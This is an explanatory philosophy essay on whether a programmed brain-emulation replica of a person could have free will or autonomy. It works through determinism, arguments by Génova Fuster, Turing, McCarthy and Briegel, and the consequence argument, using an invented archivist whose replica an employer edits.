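# Free Will in a Replicated Mind: Whether a Programmed Digital Copy of a Person Can Be an Autonomous Self

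## What does the question mean, and what kind of replica is it about?

A digital replica of a person would be a computer program that reproduces a particular person's memory, character and ways of deciding. Writers usually call creating one "mind uploading". *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading* (Warby, 2021) defines this as moving a specific person's mind, with its memories, desires, goals and preferences, from one physical base to another, usually from a brain to a computer. Nobody has done it. Philosophers who discuss it mostly ask whether the program would have a mind at all, and whether it would be the same person as the original.

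A further question is whether the replica could make its own choices or would only carry out its program. This question remains open even if the replica is assumed to be sentient, meaning that it has experiences. That assumption needs re-examining only where a theory ties freedom to consciousness. The question also doesn't depend on whether the replica is the same person as the original, since one can still ask whether a new person who merely resembles the original makes choices.

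A replica might have autonomy or free will, and the two are easy to confuse. Autonomy means governing one's conduct by one's own aims and reasons. Free will means having the control over one's choices that makes them up to oneself. Someone who keeps quiet out of cowardice may have chosen freely and still have failed to govern herself by her own aims and reasons. An automaton, as usually understood, has neither, because a mechanism produces all its behaviour and it makes no choices of its own.

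In an invented case, Ines is an archivist at a chemicals company. She is discreet and would say nothing about a padded expense claim. But if she found papers showing that the company had poisoned a town's water and hidden it, and nobody inside would act, she would take them to the regulator. Her employer scans her brain and runs a replica of her to answer questions about the archive, while Ines, unharmed, keeps working there. At first it is a faithful replica, meaning that the employer has added nothing and removed nothing. It would also go to the regulator if it were shown the same papers in the same circumstances. The employer realises this and alters the program so that the replica will not reveal anything, whatever the papers contain. It is now an edited replica, one whose makers have changed what it wants, thinks or can do.

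### Copying a brain and copying a record

The two proposals for making such a program differ in what they copy. In brain emulation, engineers scan a brain and run a model of its parts and their connections. The other proposal starts from the words, pictures and data a person has left behind. Martine Rothblatt gives the best-known version in *What Are Mindclones?* Her "mindclone" combines a "mindfile", the stored record of a person's thoughts, recollections, feelings, beliefs and values, with "mindware", software that uses and updates the mindfile and that its makers have set to work as a functional equivalent of the person's mind. Rothblatt also holds that a mindclone and its original remain one person even if they stop sharing experiences, but that claim about identity can be set aside here.

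The difference between the two methods matters because a record leaves so much out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows an older usage in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce its internal workings, while an emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none.

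Ines has never exposed anyone. She would do so under the right conditions, but those conditions have not arisen, and her emails may contain no trace of this disposition. Two mindclones built from the same emails could agree on everything she ever wrote and still differ on whether to expose someone. In each case, the makers' software would have determined the choice because the emails did not. Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that emulation has an advantage here, because a model that copies the mechanism can be right about behaviour that was missing from the data. They compare this to weather forecasting, where modelling the currents of the atmosphere should cope better with unprecedented weather than extrapolating from the last few days' temperatures.

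So Ines's replica is a brain emulation. Its perfect faithfulness is a generous assumption. Linssen and Koene point out that any real emulation would trade off detail against cost, and that connections missed when reconstructing a brain from a scan could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. A replica with such damage would be a poor copy, neither faithful nor edited in the sense above.

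### How far brain emulation has got

Brain emulation has got as far as the fruit fly, with reservations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The work has three parts: recording what the neurons of a living brain do, mapping how they connect, and running a model that fits both. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously and individually. The nearest attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the nervous system in a roundworm with 302 neurons. Complete wiring diagrams down to the single synapse (the junction between two neurons) exist for the roundworm and the fruit fly. In the mouse, researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of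 its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A map of a whole human brain at that resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested what a wiring diagram can do without training. They turned the map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, kept the settings of an earlier published model, and connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules. One rule turned smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other turned the firing of leg neurons into steps. Across nine arenas with walls in the way, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's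 number of connections and their signs, the figure fell to 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, it fell to 2%. The flies' success therefore depended on both the particular wiring and their responses to what they sensed along the way.

The same experiments show what a map of connections lacks. In the model, the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump did not activate its motor neuron, because that link is partly electrical in a real fly and the map records only chemical synapses. Smells also made 68% of the relevant cells fire in the model, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

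Another gap is that Minnick and colleagues measured their model against what biologists know about flies in general, whereas a replica of Ines has to decide as Ines does. Even flies have something like individual character. Zanichelli and colleagues cite work in which genetically identical flies kept their own left- or right-turning habits for days. Reproducing one particular fly's habits would be a harder test than finding the odour, and closer to the test that matters for a replica of a person.

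In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the start-up Eon Systems, made the bolder claim that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and was connected to a virtual body, but that Eon had not released this connection, the novel part of the work. Neuroscientists cited in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) thought the published evidence was too thin to support such a large claim. Andregg also said he believed the fly was conscious in a limited way. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, written after a wave of online stunts with virtual flies, flatly denied that anyone had uploaded a fly or that the virtual brains were conscious.

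Estimates for a human brain run to decades. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's work on a 175-page report about the subject, suggests that readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer, though not in the next few years. Computing power may not be the main obstacle. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick identifies the main difficulty as measuring one living person's brain completely enough to know what should go into the model. The most detailed maps come from dead tissue that technicians have fixed and sliced, so the painless scan given to the fictional Ines does not exist.

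### Three things called "programming"

People who doubt that a replica could choose tend to say that it would only follow its programming. "Programming" can mean at least three different things here, and much of the confusion about replicas comes from switching between them. The division below is a working one made for this question and is not established in the literature.

One is the set of rules that run the model. Linssen and Koene describe an emulation as a list of quantities that change (the state), a list of quantities that stay put or change slowly (the parameters), and rules for getting from one moment's state to the next. The software applies the rules over and over in small steps of time. For the kind of model neuron that Minnick and colleagues used, the rule in its simplest form is

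V(next) = V + (Δt/τ) × (V(rest) − V) + input

where V is the neuron's voltage, V(rest) the level to which it sinks when left alone, Δt the length of the time step, and τ a constant that sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, its signal becomes input to the neurons it connects to, and its own voltage drops back. An emulation of Ines would need much richer rules. But they would be rules of this type, and nothing in them would concern archives, employers or loyalty. They would be the same for a replica of her manager.

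Another is the character copied from the original. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) expect an emulation to start with the original's memories, personality and values at the time of the scan, then change through its own experiences. In an emulation, Ines's discretion and her intolerance of cover-ups are encoded in which neurons connect to which and how strongly, not in lines of code that state them. No programmer wrote these traits, and a technician could load them without knowing they were there.

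Makers can also add programmed limits, which are restrictions written into an edited replica, or into the system that runs it, beyond the rules needed to run the mind. The employer's ban on disclosure is one example. Somebody deliberately wrote it for a purpose that Ines does not share.

The sentence "the replica cannot go against its programming" can mean three things. If "programming" means the running rules, the sentence is true, but no more alarming than the fact that Ines cannot go against the chemistry of her neurons. If it means the character copied from Ines, the replica acts in keeping with that character, as Ines herself does. The sentence describes a restraint that someone has placed on the replica only if "programming" means an added limit, which the edited replica has and the faithful one does not. The fact that a replica must follow its running rules therefore does not show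 that anyone has restrained it. Some writers think the running rules alone rule out freedom. Their argument needs a separate answer, but it has to be based on those rules and not on an added limit.

The borders are not perfectly sharp. Feygin and colleagues suggest that the first person uploaded should be rather passive and averse to conflict. An employer who took that advice could scan an archivist meeker than Ines and get a silent replica without writing any limits. The silence would belong to the copied character, but the employer would have arranged it. Mindclones blur the borders more, because the makers' software has to fill in whatever the record leaves open about a person, and it may be hard to say where the copied character stops and the makers' additions begin.

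### Determinism, and what "automaton" has meant

The rules that run a replica worry people because they seem to fix everything it will do. Determinism is the thesis that the state of a system at one time, together with its inputs and laws, fixes all its later states. An ordinary digital program fits that description well. Even its "random" numbers usually come from a formula that begins with a value called the seed, so a run with the same seed, starting state and inputs repeats itself. Minnick and colleagues produced twenty different simulated flies from one wiring diagram by giving each its own seed, input and initial conditions.

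Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On this view, Ines decides freely when her decision comes from her own deliberation in the right way, even if that deliberation had only one possible outcome. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Sceptics agree with libertarians about what free will requires but think nobody has it. If they are right, neither Ines nor her replica has free will, so copying did not take it away.

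The word "automaton" has been used on both sides of that dispute. It comes from a Greek word for what moves of itself and was not originally an insult. In the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz called the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton, meaning that its states unfold from one another by its own nature, without anything outside pushing it. He thought this was consistent with freedom, and even part of it, since a free action has to come from the agent. For him, intelligence and acting from an inner source were two of the marks of a free being, and a being whose course was settled could still have both.

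Kant thought this was a cheat. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he took up Leibniz's phrase and replied that such freedom would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a clockwork device for roasting meat that also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. He argued that if each of my states follows from the one before, then what I do now follows from a past that is no longer in my power, whether the causes were thoughts and wishes inside me or springs and wheels. The comparison fits a replica uncomfortably well, since its makers set its first state and start it running. But Kant was writing about human beings, and his own solution was that a person, considered apart from how she appears in time, is not part of the chain of causes.

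By 1874 "automaton" had acquired another meaning. In "On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History", the biologist Thomas Huxley argued that animals are conscious, but that their consciousness accompanies the working of the body as a steam whistle accompanies the working of a locomotive, without influencing the machinery. Part of his evidence was that a frog missing the front part of its brain would still shift its feet to keep its balance on a slowly tilting hand. He extended his argument to human beings and called us "conscious automata", but still allowed us free will in the only sense he could understand, that we can often do as we like.

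Huxley's automaton bears directly on the replica because it is sentient. Even if Ines's replica feels dread as it reads the papers, the dread and the thinking that follows it may play no part in what it does. The everyday definition of an automaton combines the claim that a mechanism produces all of its behaviour with the claim that it makes no choices. Leibniz accepted something close to the first claim for human souls but denied the second. Kant thought that, within nature, the first implies the second.

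### Four accounts of autonomy

If autonomy is conduct governed by one's own aims and reasons, then whether someone is autonomous depends on what makes an aim or reason their own. Four answers have shaped the modern discussion, and each makes a different fact about Ines relevant.

Kant gave the word "autonomy" its place in ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that a will is autonomous when it is a law to itself. This law comes from reason and requires one to act only on a principle that one could will everybody to act on. A will directed by something else, such as a craving, a threat or an order, is heteronomous. Ines is autonomous in this sense if she exposes the company because she sees that anyone in her place ought to, but not if she does it to spite her manager. Personal taste has little to do with this kind of autonomy, since Kant expected every rational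 being to arrive at the same law.

Harry Frankfurt looked instead at the structure of a person's desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) he pointed out that people have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. These are called higher-order desires. His example is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts against the will he wants to have. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Suppose Ines is afraid for her job and angry about the water, and wants to act on the anger. If she does, her will is her own. Frankfurt did not think it mattered how she came to have those desires.

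In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe the control that moral responsibility requires. They don't present this as a theory of autonomy, though it bears on one. They argue that the process behind an action must be reasons-responsive, which means it can recognise reasons and lead the person to act differently when the reasons differ. They demand more of the process in recognising reasons than in acting on them. It must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense, but only some sufficient reason to act otherwise has to be one that would lead the person to do so. The process must also be the agent's own, which they think depends partly on her history. Ines's silence about the expense claim counts as reasons-responsive because graver facts would have made her speak. An edit that made the replica silent about everything would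 seem to destroy this responsiveness, although how much it destroys depends on what the edit acts on.

Libertarians think this is not enough. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Robert Kane argues that a person must be the ultimate source of her choices. If Ines speaks up because she is conscientious, she must be at least partly responsible for having become conscientious, and that responsibility cannot keep resting on earlier causes forever. At some point she must have made choices that her past did not settle, such as when she was torn between the honest course and the easy one and could have chosen either. Kane calls these self-forming actions. Ines may have performed some, but when the employer first runs her replica, it has only her memories of them.

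## Does running as a program rule out setting one's own aims?

The rules that run a faithful replica of Ines have nothing to do with archives or loyalty, but some writers think that running on such rules makes the replica unfree, however good a copy it is. Three computer scientists at the Carlos III University of Madrid, Génova Fuster, Moreno Pelayo and Parra Corredor (2022), make the fullest case in *A free mind cannot be digitally transferred*. They argue that being free means setting one's own aims, and that no computer can do this, so nobody could put a free mind on one. If they are right, either Ines was never free or the program in her employer's computer is not a complete copy of her.

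### The argument

The first half comes from an earlier paper, *Are human beings humean robots?* (2018), which Génova Fuster, signing as Génova, wrote with the philosopher Ignacio Quintanilla Navarro. They define an algorithm as a procedure that follows rules and reaches a desired result in a finite number of steps. In the paper's Portuguese translation, *São os seres humanos robôs humeanos?* (2022), they stress the words "desired result". An algorithm does something for someone, so someone outside it must have decided what it is for. A chess program made to win may lose, but it can't choose to lose. Another may play below its strength so that a beginner enjoys the game, but its makers chose that purpose too. A machine can fail at its purpose, they say, but can't change it; a washing machine that could decide to stop washing, for example, would no longer be a washing machine.

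A free being, by contrast, sets its own aims. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro call this self-determination and distinguish a modest grade of it from a radical one. In the modest grade, a person has a final aim she did not choose, but she chooses whether and how to pursue it. In the radical grade, she chooses the aim itself, and with it what sort of person to become. They prefer the radical grade but accept the modest one as enough for freedom.

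They then put the argument in symbols. A means that an algorithm computes a being's behaviour, H that the being obeys aims set in advance, and S that it is self-determined. H stands for David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning that we can use it to work out how to get what we want but not to question our wants.

A → H

H → not S

Therefore A → not S

The argument is that anything algorithmic obeys preset aims, and nothing that obeys preset aims is self-determined, so nothing algorithmic is self-determined. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro add that obeying preset aims does not make a being algorithmic, since it could obey them through some physical process that no algorithm reproduces.

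The 2022 paper also argues from how computers store programs. Early programmable machines kept programs separate from data, as in the Jacquard loom and the wartime code-breaking machines that operators programmed by moving switches and wires. Soon after the Second World War, engineers began to store a computer's instructions in the same memory as its data and in the same form. The eight bits 01000001 can stand for the number 65, the letter A or, on some processors, an instruction to add one to a stored number. Génova Fuster and colleagues compare this to a musical score, which both describes a piece and gives the musician instructions for playing it. If technicians turned Ines's mind into a file, a computer could therefore read the file as a program. They argue that a machine executing a program is not free, and conclude that no finite string of bits can completely represent the state of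 a free mind.

Génova and Quintanilla Navarro claim less than their title suggests. They don't assert that human beings are free, and allow that we may only be too complex to understand ourselves. If human minds are not free, their argument doesn't rule out copying them digitally. It also doesn't rule out an analogue transfer to something that isn't a computer, without ever turning the mind into bits. They don't think artificial free beings are impossible, only that such a being would not be a computer, and they remark that human reproduction already produces beings without preset aims.

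One objection is that some programs do select their own goals, ranking them, dropping some and adopting others as circumstances change. The paper argues that such a program is still following a higher goal, which determines how it chooses among the lower ones. It cannot reject its own selection procedure and decide to stop being a goal-selecting algorithm. Adding another level of selection would only move the fixed goal up a level.

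### Whose purpose is it?

The argument uses "program" in two senses. In the part about purposes, a program is something people made to get a result. In the part about storage, it is any string of bits that a computer can execute. Suppose a faulty chip fills with random bits, from which nobody wanted any result, and the computer executes them. If those bits are an algorithm, then an algorithm doesn't need a purpose, and the argument's first premise is false. If they aren't, then the fact that a computer can execute Ines's file doesn't show that the file is the kind of algorithm that excludes freedom.

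Being readable as a program is also different from running as one. Génova Fuster and colleagues hold that if the mind is free, even a digital transfer from one living brain to another is impossible. But if surgeons could use the file as a plan for rebuilding a living brain, no computer would be executing it. They rightly point out that a musical score is not a self-determined being, but the question is whether what someone makes from the file is free, which doesn't require the file itself to be free.

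They could answer that the purpose belongs to the emulator, the software that runs the file. The emulator's purpose is to compute each state of the model brain correctly from the previous one, and it would do that equally well whether the replica stayed loyal to the company or resigned. If the replica went to the regulator and convinced no one, the replica would have failed even though the emulator had worked correctly. Likewise, engineers design a processor to execute instructions, while the spreadsheet running on it is for doing accounts, and a mistake in the accounts need not be a fault in the processor.

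A spreadsheet still gets its purpose from a maker, so the split alone does not show that the replica's aims are its own, only that they don't come from the emulator's purpose. The employer also has a purpose, which is to get answers about the archive. But it hired the human Ines for much the same reason, and nobody infers that she can never give up the aim of answering questions about the archive.

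Génova and Quintanilla Navarro come close to this case when they discuss machines that imitate people. Such a machine would have the preset aim of imitating a being that has no preset aim, and they ask how anyone could specify behaviour that nobody has specified. This is a fair question about software designed to match a person's outputs, but engineers making a brain emulation would not need to answer it. They would specify neurons and connections, and the behaviour would follow from those.

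The 2018 paper also contains an example that helps the case for the replica more than intended. It describes the teams at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, who carried out computations step by step under strict discipline. The group worked as a computer only because its members suppressed their own initiative. The paper concludes that free parts do not make a free whole, so a computer would not be free even if elementary particles somehow were. But if the freedom of the parts does not pass to the whole, it is hard to see why their lack of freedom must, especially since no single neuron in Ines's head sets aims either.

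Their reply about goal-selecting programs looks different once we distinguish the emulator from the replica. The replica cannot stop obeying the rules it runs on, just as Ines cannot stop obeying her brain chemistry. Self-determination seems to require that she can question any particular aim, including the ones by which she judges the rest. She might come to think that her discretion had always been cowardice and that she should live differently. A faithful replica could reach the same conclusion, and the emulator would compute that change of mind like any other sequence of states.

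It is harder to explain where Ines's ultimate standard comes from. If she adopts a new aim because it fits an older one, the older aim guided her choice, but if nothing guided it, the choice looks arbitrary. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro acknowledge this problem of arbitrariness but say they will not try to solve it. Robert Kane tries to solve it with self-forming actions, which are choices that a person's past does not settle. The problem arises for anyone who is supposed to have chosen her own highest aims, whether or not she runs as a program.

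### What counts as coming from outside

The authors also argue for their conclusion without relying on purposes. They call a being "hetero-determined", or determined from outside, when its behaviour follows entirely from the stimuli it receives and the processing that turns them into a response. They explicitly include neurological processing. They say that a computer's processing rules came from its programmer, and a human being's came from genes, upbringing and surroundings. Adding chance would not make a being self-determined, because they count random behaviour as undetermined.

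By this definition, Ines is unfree if her brain produces her behaviour in the way neuroscientists usually suppose, with or without some random noise. Her replica would be unfree too, but not because it was copied. To count Ines as free, the authors need something in her conduct that neither her brain processes nor chance can explain. They reject Descartes' answer, an immaterial mind that acts on the body, and leave the relation between mind and matter unsolved. They also say that human beings are without doubt physical systems, and that a physical system flexible enough to set its own goals is conceivable. They don't explain how such a system would avoid being determined from outside, as they define it.

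Suppose something in Ines affects what she does, but no computation can capture it. A brain emulation would lack it and sooner or later behave differently from her, so a faithful replica of her could not exist. That would be an important discovery about brains, but it would have to come from studying them, since the definition of an algorithm doesn't describe what neurons do. If computation does capture everything that moves her, the definition makes her as unfree as the replica. In either case, Ines cannot be free while a faithful replica of her is unfree.

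The only remaining difference is that somebody wrote the computer's rules and nobody wrote the brain's. This may matter for other reasons, but the brain's processing is just as much "from outside" as the computer's, in the sense Génova Fuster and colleagues use. They say that the stimuli and the programs both come from outside the being, and Ines did not pick her genes or her upbringing. A compatibilist would reject this definition. Harry Frankfurt, for example, does not require Ines to have originated her desires, even the higher-order ones. Génova Fuster and colleagues discuss his view and reply that someone who cannot propose her own higher-order goals is not really free. This reply restates their definition, which they offer as a reasonable one rather than one Frankfurt must accept.

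The 2018 paper openly states that a computer's inability to change its goal follows from the meaning of the terms. Proving something from definitions is legitimate, but here it limits what the proof can show about the replica. According to the paper, a robot that could select its own goals would no longer be a robot, though it would still be an electronic device. So if the device running Ines's replica set its own aims, it would not count as a computer under the paper's definitions. Deciding whether the argument applies to the replica therefore requires already knowing whether the replica sets its own aims.

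They nonetheless think that the result holds for computers of every era. Lavazza (2018), in *Human Beings and Robots*, is more cautious. He also thinks that a particular kind of purposiveness separates people from smart robots, but he adds "for now".

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The idea that a machine can only carry out someone else's intentions is much older than the stored program. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace warned that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her warning is about ideas more than aims, but a machine that originates nothing presumably doesn't originate aims either.

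In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered the objection that a machine never does anything really new by asking who could be sure that his own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the result of following well-known principles. He answered the objection that a machine can never surprise us by reporting that machines often surprised him, which he attributed largely to his own hasty calculations. He argued that people wrongly assume they know all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know the fact.

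The reply about surprise is weaker than it first seems. Ines's employer might load her faithful replica and be astonished when it wrote to the regulator, but this would show only that the employer had not worked out what it had loaded. The result of a long division can surprise someone in the same way. The employer's surprise does show that nobody ordered the disclosure, which is enough to answer Lovelace's words taken literally, but it doesn't show that the aim behind the disclosure was the replica's own.

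Turing made a better argument later in the paper, when he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which hold only for a time, and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws without changing the Constitution's rules for making them.

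A brain emulation has the same two layers, since the rules that run it stay fixed while its connections change with experience. A year after the scan, the replica might care about things that Ines had never considered and no engineer had written down. Critics can still say that the fixed rules and the year's events together produced these new concerns. Turing's remark about the planted seed suggests the reply that human teaching works the same way.

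### What a program can do and won't

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", tried to explain in *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000) what it would mean for a program to have a choice. He thought that useful robots would need some free will and that engineers would have to design it into them. He took as his motto "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy at age four.

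To show that this sentence can be true of a deterministic machine, he used very small ones. Imagine three machines connected by wires, each starting in state 0. At every tick of a clock the state of machine 2 changes by the rule

a₂(next) = a₂ + s₁ + 2 × s₃

where s₁ and s₃ are the signals from machines 1 and 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 when its own state is 0 and a 1 otherwise. Machine 3 stays in state 0 and sends 0. At the first tick machine 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 2, and since no signal is negative it never comes back down. It will never be in state 1. McCarthy then imagines cutting the wire that leaves machine 1 and feeding in signals by hand. A signal of 1 at the start would have put machine 2 in state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from machine 1 carries machine 2 past the mark.

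On this account, what an agent can do depends on what its outputs would bring about, not on what causes them. McCarthy saw that the answer varies with where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the boundary is at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some motion of his joints would take him over it. If it is at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If it is at the point where he decides, he can't dial a private telephone number that he doesn't know. McCarthy thought each of these senses of "can" was useful and did not look for a single correct one.

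Any device with an output has abilities in this sense, so McCarthy also asked what it takes to use them. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes a process with two stages. The agent works out the available actions and what would result from each. Then it does the one whose result it prefers. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in a situation s, this gives

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s); otherwise a₂

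The first stage treats both actions as open, although the whole process, including the preference, may be deterministic. A chess program that compares moves has this minimal free will. McCarthy thinks a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably doesn't, and neither does a person who acts from trained reflex. Blum and Blum (2022) base a related account on the fact that computation takes time, and apply it to a robot in a deterministic world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules.

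McCarthy compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One compares the consequences of its moves, and the other looks up each position in a table that lists the move to make. They could play exactly the same games, but McCarthy attributes free will only to the first, because he thinks free will depends on a program's internal structure. A brain emulation of Ines copies the structure by which she deliberates. A mindclone made from her emails might give the same answers by other means, in which case it might not be choosing in McCarthy's sense.

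McCarthy explains how a program could choose much more fully than how it could set its aims. He takes the agent's preferences as given and says that a real theory of them is beyond his scope. His chess program chooses among moves but doesn't evaluate whether winning matters. Génova and Quintanilla Navarro could accept every formula in his theory and still call the program a slave of its purpose. McCarthy does consider agents that think about their own choices, such as a student who learns mathematics to have more careers open to her, or someone who closes off options because she doesn't trust her future preferences. Such an agent treats what it will want later as something it can affect now. That is closer to setting aims, though he left this part of the theory unfinished.

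### Briegel's agent and its memories

In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), the physicist Hans Briegel took up the discomfort that McCarthy had set aside. We hesitate to credit a computer with free will, he thought, because its program determines its next step. Adding randomness to the program does not help, because the agent only goes from being the slave of a deterministic program to being the slave of a random one, a phrase he credited to the physicist Sandu Popescu. Briegel instead proposed changing what the randomness acts on.

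Briegel's agent has a memory made of "clips", very short episodes of things it has perceived and done. Links connect the clips, and each link has a probability. When the agent perceives something, a related clip becomes active. That clip activates a neighbour, chosen according to the probabilities on its links, and the neighbour activates another in the same way. This random walk through memory replays pieces of past experience in new orders before the agent acts. It ends when it reaches a clip with some feature that triggers action. Briegel calls the process projective simulation, because the agent tries out possible futures in its memory.

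In a richer version, the agent also alters clips and combines them into episodes that never happened, which can trigger action just as real memories can. After the agent acts, an evaluation of the result makes some links in the network more likely and others less likely, and changes their emotional tags. New experiences add new clips.

Suppose something like this happened in Ines. The papers about the poisoned water might remind her of the padded expense claim and her silence about it, and then of a colleague who once wrote to a newspaper. She might then imagine a visit to the regulator that combines parts of all three. Although she has never made such a visit, the idea could still move her to go.

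Briegel thought this was more than slavery to chance because the randomness produces variations on behaviour that experience has already shaped, and the agent explores them before it commits itself. Random changes to an ordinary logic circuit would more likely ruin what the circuit computes. He wanted genuine randomness from quantum physics, and noted that engineers could build quantum components into a robot even if brains turned out not to use them. He claimed only a primitive form of freedom for an agent that always obeys physical law, and did not offer a theory of consciousness or of how the brain works, or an explanation of human freedom.

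The mechanism explains how an agent can act on ideas that nobody put into it, which is a better answer to Lovelace than machines' ability to surprise us. It is less clear that the agent is no longer run by a program. Programmers could write the walk through the clips as an ordinary algorithm with a random-number generator, and the recombined memories would guide the agent in the same way if the numbers came from a formula. Briegel would say that the agent then lacked true spontaneity, but McCarthy agreed with those who think that quantum randomness makes no difference to free will. Génova Fuster and colleagues would still see the agent as a mixture of outside determination and chance.

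The agent's aims are a more serious difficulty. In the simple version that Briegel describes, the agent learns from rewards and can invent new ways of acting, but its makers decide what earns a reward, and so what counts as acting well. Unlike Briegel's agent and McCarthy's chess program, Ines's faithful replica would not need anyone to write a reward or a scoring rule for it, because the engineers copied the circuits by which Ines feels satisfaction, shame or indignation. The replica would judge its own actions by her standards, and it could revise those standards as she can.

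## Can a replica choose if its program fixes what it will do?

A faithful replica of Ines could revise its standards as she can. But if its program is deterministic, its starting state and inputs fix which revisions it will make and whether it will go to the regulator. Randal Koene discusses this worry in a section of *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) headed "Is a computer too deterministic to house a mind?" He says theoretical debates occasionally take up determinism and computation "in the Von Neumann sense", meaning on a machine that carries out stored instructions one after another. His main interest is engineering. He finds general-purpose computers convenient for brain emulation because engineers can easily change the model's functions, but he thinks a mature emulation will need hardware suited to it.

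Better hardware would not remove the worry that the program fixes the replica's choices. A chip that works more like a network of neurons can still be deterministic, and an ordinary computer can take in random numbers from outside. It is more useful to compare the replica with Ines herself, since her brain may fix her decisions just as much as the program fixes the replica's.

### The parity argument

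If lawlike processes in Ines's brain settle what she decides, a faithful replica goes through the same processes, and its decisions are no more fixed than hers. If instead chance plays a part, engineers can feed random numbers into the model wherever chance enters the brain, with the same odds. Either way, determinism gives no reason to think the replica less free than Ines. This is the parity argument, and a sceptic about free will can accept it, because it doesn't show that either of them is free.

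In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) discusses a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. They suggested imitating the brain's noise with pseudo-random numbers, which a formula produces from a seed. Shores asks what it would mean to copy a slot machine. A copy that gave the original's result on every pull would make the original predictable, while one with the same odds but its own results would keep what matters most in a slot machine. Likewise, if chance plays a part in Ines's decisions, a faithful replica has to match her odds but may still decide differently on the same day.

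The argument assumes that laws and chance account for every decision, and that a computer can reproduce both. Shores doubts the second assumption. He cites findings that the brain's noise may be "wild", with lasting effects and extreme events far more common than a bell curve predicts. But programmers can generate noise with those features too, so these findings look like a reason to model the noise carefully.

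Libertarians are more likely to attack the first assumption. Some, called agent-causal libertarians, hold that the person herself, rather than any event inside her, lawlike or random, settles what she does. If Ines has that power, copying her neurons may not copy it. Other libertarians don't believe in such a power but will want to know where the random numbers come from.

### The consequence argument

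Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known modern argument that determinism rules out free will. He argued that nobody has a say in what happened before they were born or in the laws of nature, and that if determinism is true, everything people do follows from these. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out a formal version in *When the Will is Free*. In their version, P₀ is a complete description of the world at some moment before there were human beings, L is the laws of nature, and P is any truth, such as that Ines went to the regulator. □ means "necessarily", and N means "this is true, and no one has any choice about it".

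1. □((P₀ & L) → P). This is what determinism implies.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)). This restates step 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)). No one has a choice about a necessary truth, a rule called Alpha.
4. N P₀. No one has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from 3 and 4 by a rule called Beta: if no one has a choice about p, or about the fact that p leads to q, then no one has a choice about q.
6. N L. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
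7. N P. This follows from 5 and 6 by Beta again.

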